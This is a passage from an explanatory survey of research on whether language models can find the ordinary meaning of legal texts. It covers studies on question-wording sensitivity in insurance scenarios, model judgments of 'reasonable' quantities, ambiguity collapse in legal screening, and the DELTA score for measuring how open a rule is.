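Some evidence supports using models to find ordinary meaning. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez compared lay readers' judgments with court decisions that had relied on plain meaning. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can track lay consensus at least as well as the court did. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) finds that models make legal judgments like laypeople's in several ways, even where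 these conflict with legal doctrine. For example, both people and models gave more weight to social norms than to economic considerations when judging negligence. But the models often exaggerated or understated such effects.

Critics reply that Newsom's argument confuses knowing how people use a word with knowing what they say about it. A model may learn from millions of sentences how people use "landscaping", but when asked what the word means, it may instead draw on dictionary definitions and online discussions. This worry is plausible because Song and colleagues found that models' answers about grammar agreed only weakly with the models' own probabilities. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) treats reliability as a separate problem, since a model could give the same answer every time and still not measure how people understand a text.

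A lawyer or judge could also engage in "prompt shopping", rewording a question until the model gives the desired answer. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn of accidental misuse and deliberate abuse, and recommend using models only alongside other tools. According to Purushothama and colleagues, an earlier study by Choi tested the risk with 2,000 paraphrases of each of Hoffman and Arbel's five contract disputes and found that models were highly sensitive to wording. Some paraphrases also changed the content, so a fair test needed more cases and stricter control of the wording.

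### A test with 138 insurance claims

Purushothama and colleagues took 138 short scenarios, all based on real insurance policies, from an earlier human study. In one, a policy covers "car accessories", and a minor accident damages a satellite navigation device in the car. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged whether the policies covered such claims, answering "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Each scenario received about 30 judgments.

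The researchers gave the scenarios to 15 models: GPT-4, GPT-2 and 13 open models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families with up to 70 billion parameters. They chose mostly models with little or no post-training, because they wanted to test Newsom's claim that a large amount of text is enough. For each scenario they asked nine versions of the question and added up the probabilities of first tokens such as "yes", "Yes" and "YES". The basic version told the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed word, then asked, "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" The others

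- reversed the order to "no or yes";
- asked whether John was not covered;
- asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that he was covered or was not covered (four versions);
- offered the two answers as options A and B, in either order.

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine versions. This understates the models' consistency, because a single differing answer counts as a failure, and one version asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, which is hard for people too. A less strict measure, which can be calculated from the published counts, is the share of answers that went against a model's majority verdict on the same scenario.

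| Model | "Covered" on the basic question, out of 138 | Answers against own majority | Best R² with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 29% | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 75 | 30% | 0.27 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 44% | 0.01 |
| Tossing a coin | about 69 | 36% | about 0 |

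Across all 15 models, 32% of answers differed from the model's own majority answer, which is only slightly more consistent than coin flips would be. GPT-4 was considerably more consistent, with at least seven of its nine answers agreeing in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

Much of the inconsistency had little to do with the disputed words. If a model answered "yes" to everything and always chose the same letter, its verdicts would split five to four on every scenario, because "yes" means "covered" in some versions of the question and "not covered" in others. The instruction-tuned Llama 1B split five to four on 129 scenarios. It was repeating the same reply rather than applying a shifting boundary for a word like "accessory". Six of the models gave the same verdict on at least 127 scenarios when asked the basic question, and Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks.

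The form of the question still mattered in larger models. Switching from "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Llama 70B. Four of the nine versions of the question accounted for two thirds of the minority verdicts. Three of these combined agreement or disagreement with a negative or contrary statement, and the fourth was one of the lettered lists. The answers to the other five versions were unanimous in 33% of cases, compared with the 6% expected from coin tosses.

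### Agreement with people on the claims

To compare models with people, the researchers calculated a score by subtracting a model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered". They then tested how well a straight line fitted to these scores predicted the share of people who said "covered". R² is the proportion of the variation in that share that the line explains. GPT-4's R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. Purushothama and colleagues call this moderate, though it is higher than most of the correlations for typicality. It was the best result for any model on any version of the question. On one version, Llama 70B's scores fell as the share of people who said "covered" rose.

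GPT-4 judged 77 claims to be covered, close to the human majority's 84, but its probabilities were more extreme than the split among people. According to the fitted line, just over 80% of people on average said "covered" when GPT-4 gave that answer all the probability, and about 30% still said it when GPT-4 gave it none. A judge who took GPT-4's certainty for public consensus would therefore overlook a substantial minority.

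GPT-4 matched the human majority on 83% of the claims with the best cut-off for its scores, while always answering "covered" would match 61%. Purushothama and colleagues argue that an error rate of one in six makes GPT-4 unsuitable as a tool for judges. Whether it does depends on how often judges get ordinary meaning wrong without GPT-4, which their experiment did not measure. Martínez's study is more relevant to Hoffman and Arbel's argument because it compares models with courts.

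Some of the errors may also come from the question the model was asked. In one scenario, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". A sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people said she was covered, while GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The obvious reason to reject the claim is that paint isn't water, but the researchers had told the model to consider only how people would understand "internal source". A bathtub in the house is an internal source, so GPT-4 may have answered that narrower question correctly.

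### Newer models and "reasonable"

A 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios, with new human judgments and fewer versions of the question. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's answers changed relatively little when the question was reworded, but they still matched people's judgments poorly. Better handling of negation probably explains part of the improvement in consistency. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 93% on doubly negated logic questions without reasoning and 95% with it. Nobody appears to have run the nine-version test on the strongest models of late 2026.

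Newer work has also examined "reasonable", probably the most common vague term in law. Grocery stores, for example, must clean up spills within a reasonable time, but no statute sets the number of minutes. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people for reasonable quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Another 250 people gave the ideal quantity instead. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and some models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also favoured governments and companies more than the human answers did, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

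The spread is narrow partly because the study asked each model the same question 20 times. The bias towards governments and companies is more troubling for courts, because it could consistently move the boundary of "reasonable" in favour of one side, and testing the models with reworded questions would not detect it.

### A forced yes or no

When a rule leaves a case open, a yes or no answer can hide that somebody had to make a choice. This is the legal form of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse. They give the example of an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having staff review each book. It is debatable whether a novel that mentions a sexual assault in one sentence depicts a sex act, but a list of books to remove doesn't show which decisions were debatable.

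Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that, besides hiding other readings and borderline cases, a model may replace the user's reasons with its own and present the result as neutral. The power to interpret legal rules also shifts from officials, who must justify their decisions, to the companies that build the models. Some openness in a rule can be useful because it makes people think about what the rule is for. The researchers give the example of roads with some markings and signals removed, which may reduce accidents because drivers have to pay more attention to each other.

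Judges also have to decide unclear cases. In Snell's case, a court had to decide whether his insurer had a duty to defend him, and could not answer that he was 55% covered. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions settle open questions all the time, and that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful. But they see three differences between models and human decision-makers. One model can settle the same question for many users, people tend to treat its answer as final, and its decisions usually lack the published reasons and rights of appeal that come with a court's.

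The last difference depends on who is using the model. Newsom and Deahl published their questions, so anyone who thinks Deahl's was loaded can object. LawNext's *Should Courts Use ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that in *Ross* the majority and dissent both cited ChatGPT and another judge wrote separately about its use. The school district's use of ChatGPT is a better example of the danger, because the district could have settled the law's meaning one book at a time, without a judge or a hearing.

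Scale is an argument both for and against using models. Suppose 60% of judges would call a certain trampoline landscaping. Without a model, people with identical claims win or lose depending on their judge. If every judge follows a model that always gives the majority answer, they all win. This treats like cases alike, which is good in a legal system, but it also removes the conflicting decisions that help higher courts and legislators see that a rule is unclear.

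A model can avoid some of this by reporting doubt. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". They were less certain on questions where the three human annotators disagreed. When a model differed from an annotator, the model had usually chosen the uncertain option while the annotator took a side. A judge still has to decide the case, but knowing that it is doubtful may lead her to look, for example, at the purpose of the rule instead of the dictionary.

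### Measuring how open a rule is

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is so vague that people have to guess what it means. Knowing how open to interpretation a rule is before it causes disputes would help legislators. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a score, DELTA, that measures how much people disagree when they apply a rule to specific cases. Like many researchers, they use "ambiguity" to include vagueness.

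Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who says that the rule permits the case and does not prohibit it scores 1, and one who says the opposite scores 0. Answering "no" to both questions, or "yes" to both, gives 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

For each case, d is 0 when everyone agrees on whether the rule permits or prohibits it, and 1 when the average judgment is 0.5. The DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases. Suppose ten people apply "no vehicles in the park" to three cases.

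| Case | Raters who say the rule permits it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery van | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Wheelchair | 9 of 10 | 0.36 |
| Skateboard | 5 of 10 | 1 |

The rule scores 0.45. Adding three clear cases, such as a bus, a lorry and a picnic basket, would halve the score even if the rule stayed the same. DELTA can therefore compare rules only when the same raters have applied them to the same cases, as Dong and colleagues point out.

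The score also splits exactly into two parts, one for each rater's indecision and one for differences between raters. Five people are sure that the rule permits the skateboard and five are sure that it doesn't, so all the disagreement is between raters. If all ten had scored it 0.5, d would still be 1, but all of it would come from the raters' indecision. A single round of yes/no answers about chess could not make this distinction.

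On the first part, a rater may give a score of 0.5 even when certain about the case. Dong and colleagues' example is a rule against using AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A rater may be certain that the rule neither prohibits nor expressly permits this. If every rater thinks so, the case gets the maximum vagueness score even though they all agree. A rule could thus look extremely vague merely because it does not address most of the cases.

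Recruiting people for every rule would be expensive, so the researchers also built a version that uses language models throughout. GPT-5 writes difficult cases by looking for situations that one rule allows and another forbids. It also invents pairs of raters with opposed outlooks, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then writes a paragraph about each rater's values and answers as that rater would. The researchers added the paragraph because just telling a model to adopt an identity produced too narrow a range of answers. They typically used 30 simulated raters and 50 to 60 cases.

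They compared the two versions on 20 university speech policies, which they had written to range from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to very precise rules. The simulated scores had a substantial positive correlation with human raters' scores. Because the policies differ so widely, the test provides little evidence of whether the method could separate two similar drafts. A second, harder test included policies that sound decisive but cause disagreement when people apply them, and others that sound vague but that people apply consistently. DELTA distinguished the two kinds, while a model that rated the ambiguity of the text directly could not. This suggests that asking a model to apply a rule is more informative than asking it how clear the rule is.

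Dong and colleagues then used the simulated version to test the common belief that vague wording helps people compromise. In two large public discussions, statements with higher DELTA scores did not attract broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

The best evidence that such scores matter would come from real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal, in which a language model scored the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a described event happens. Given a contract that people later disputed and one they did not, the scores identified the disputed one about 75% of the time. That study used a checklist made for such contracts. A similar test of DELTA could compare statutes that have led to litigation over a word with similar statutes that have not.
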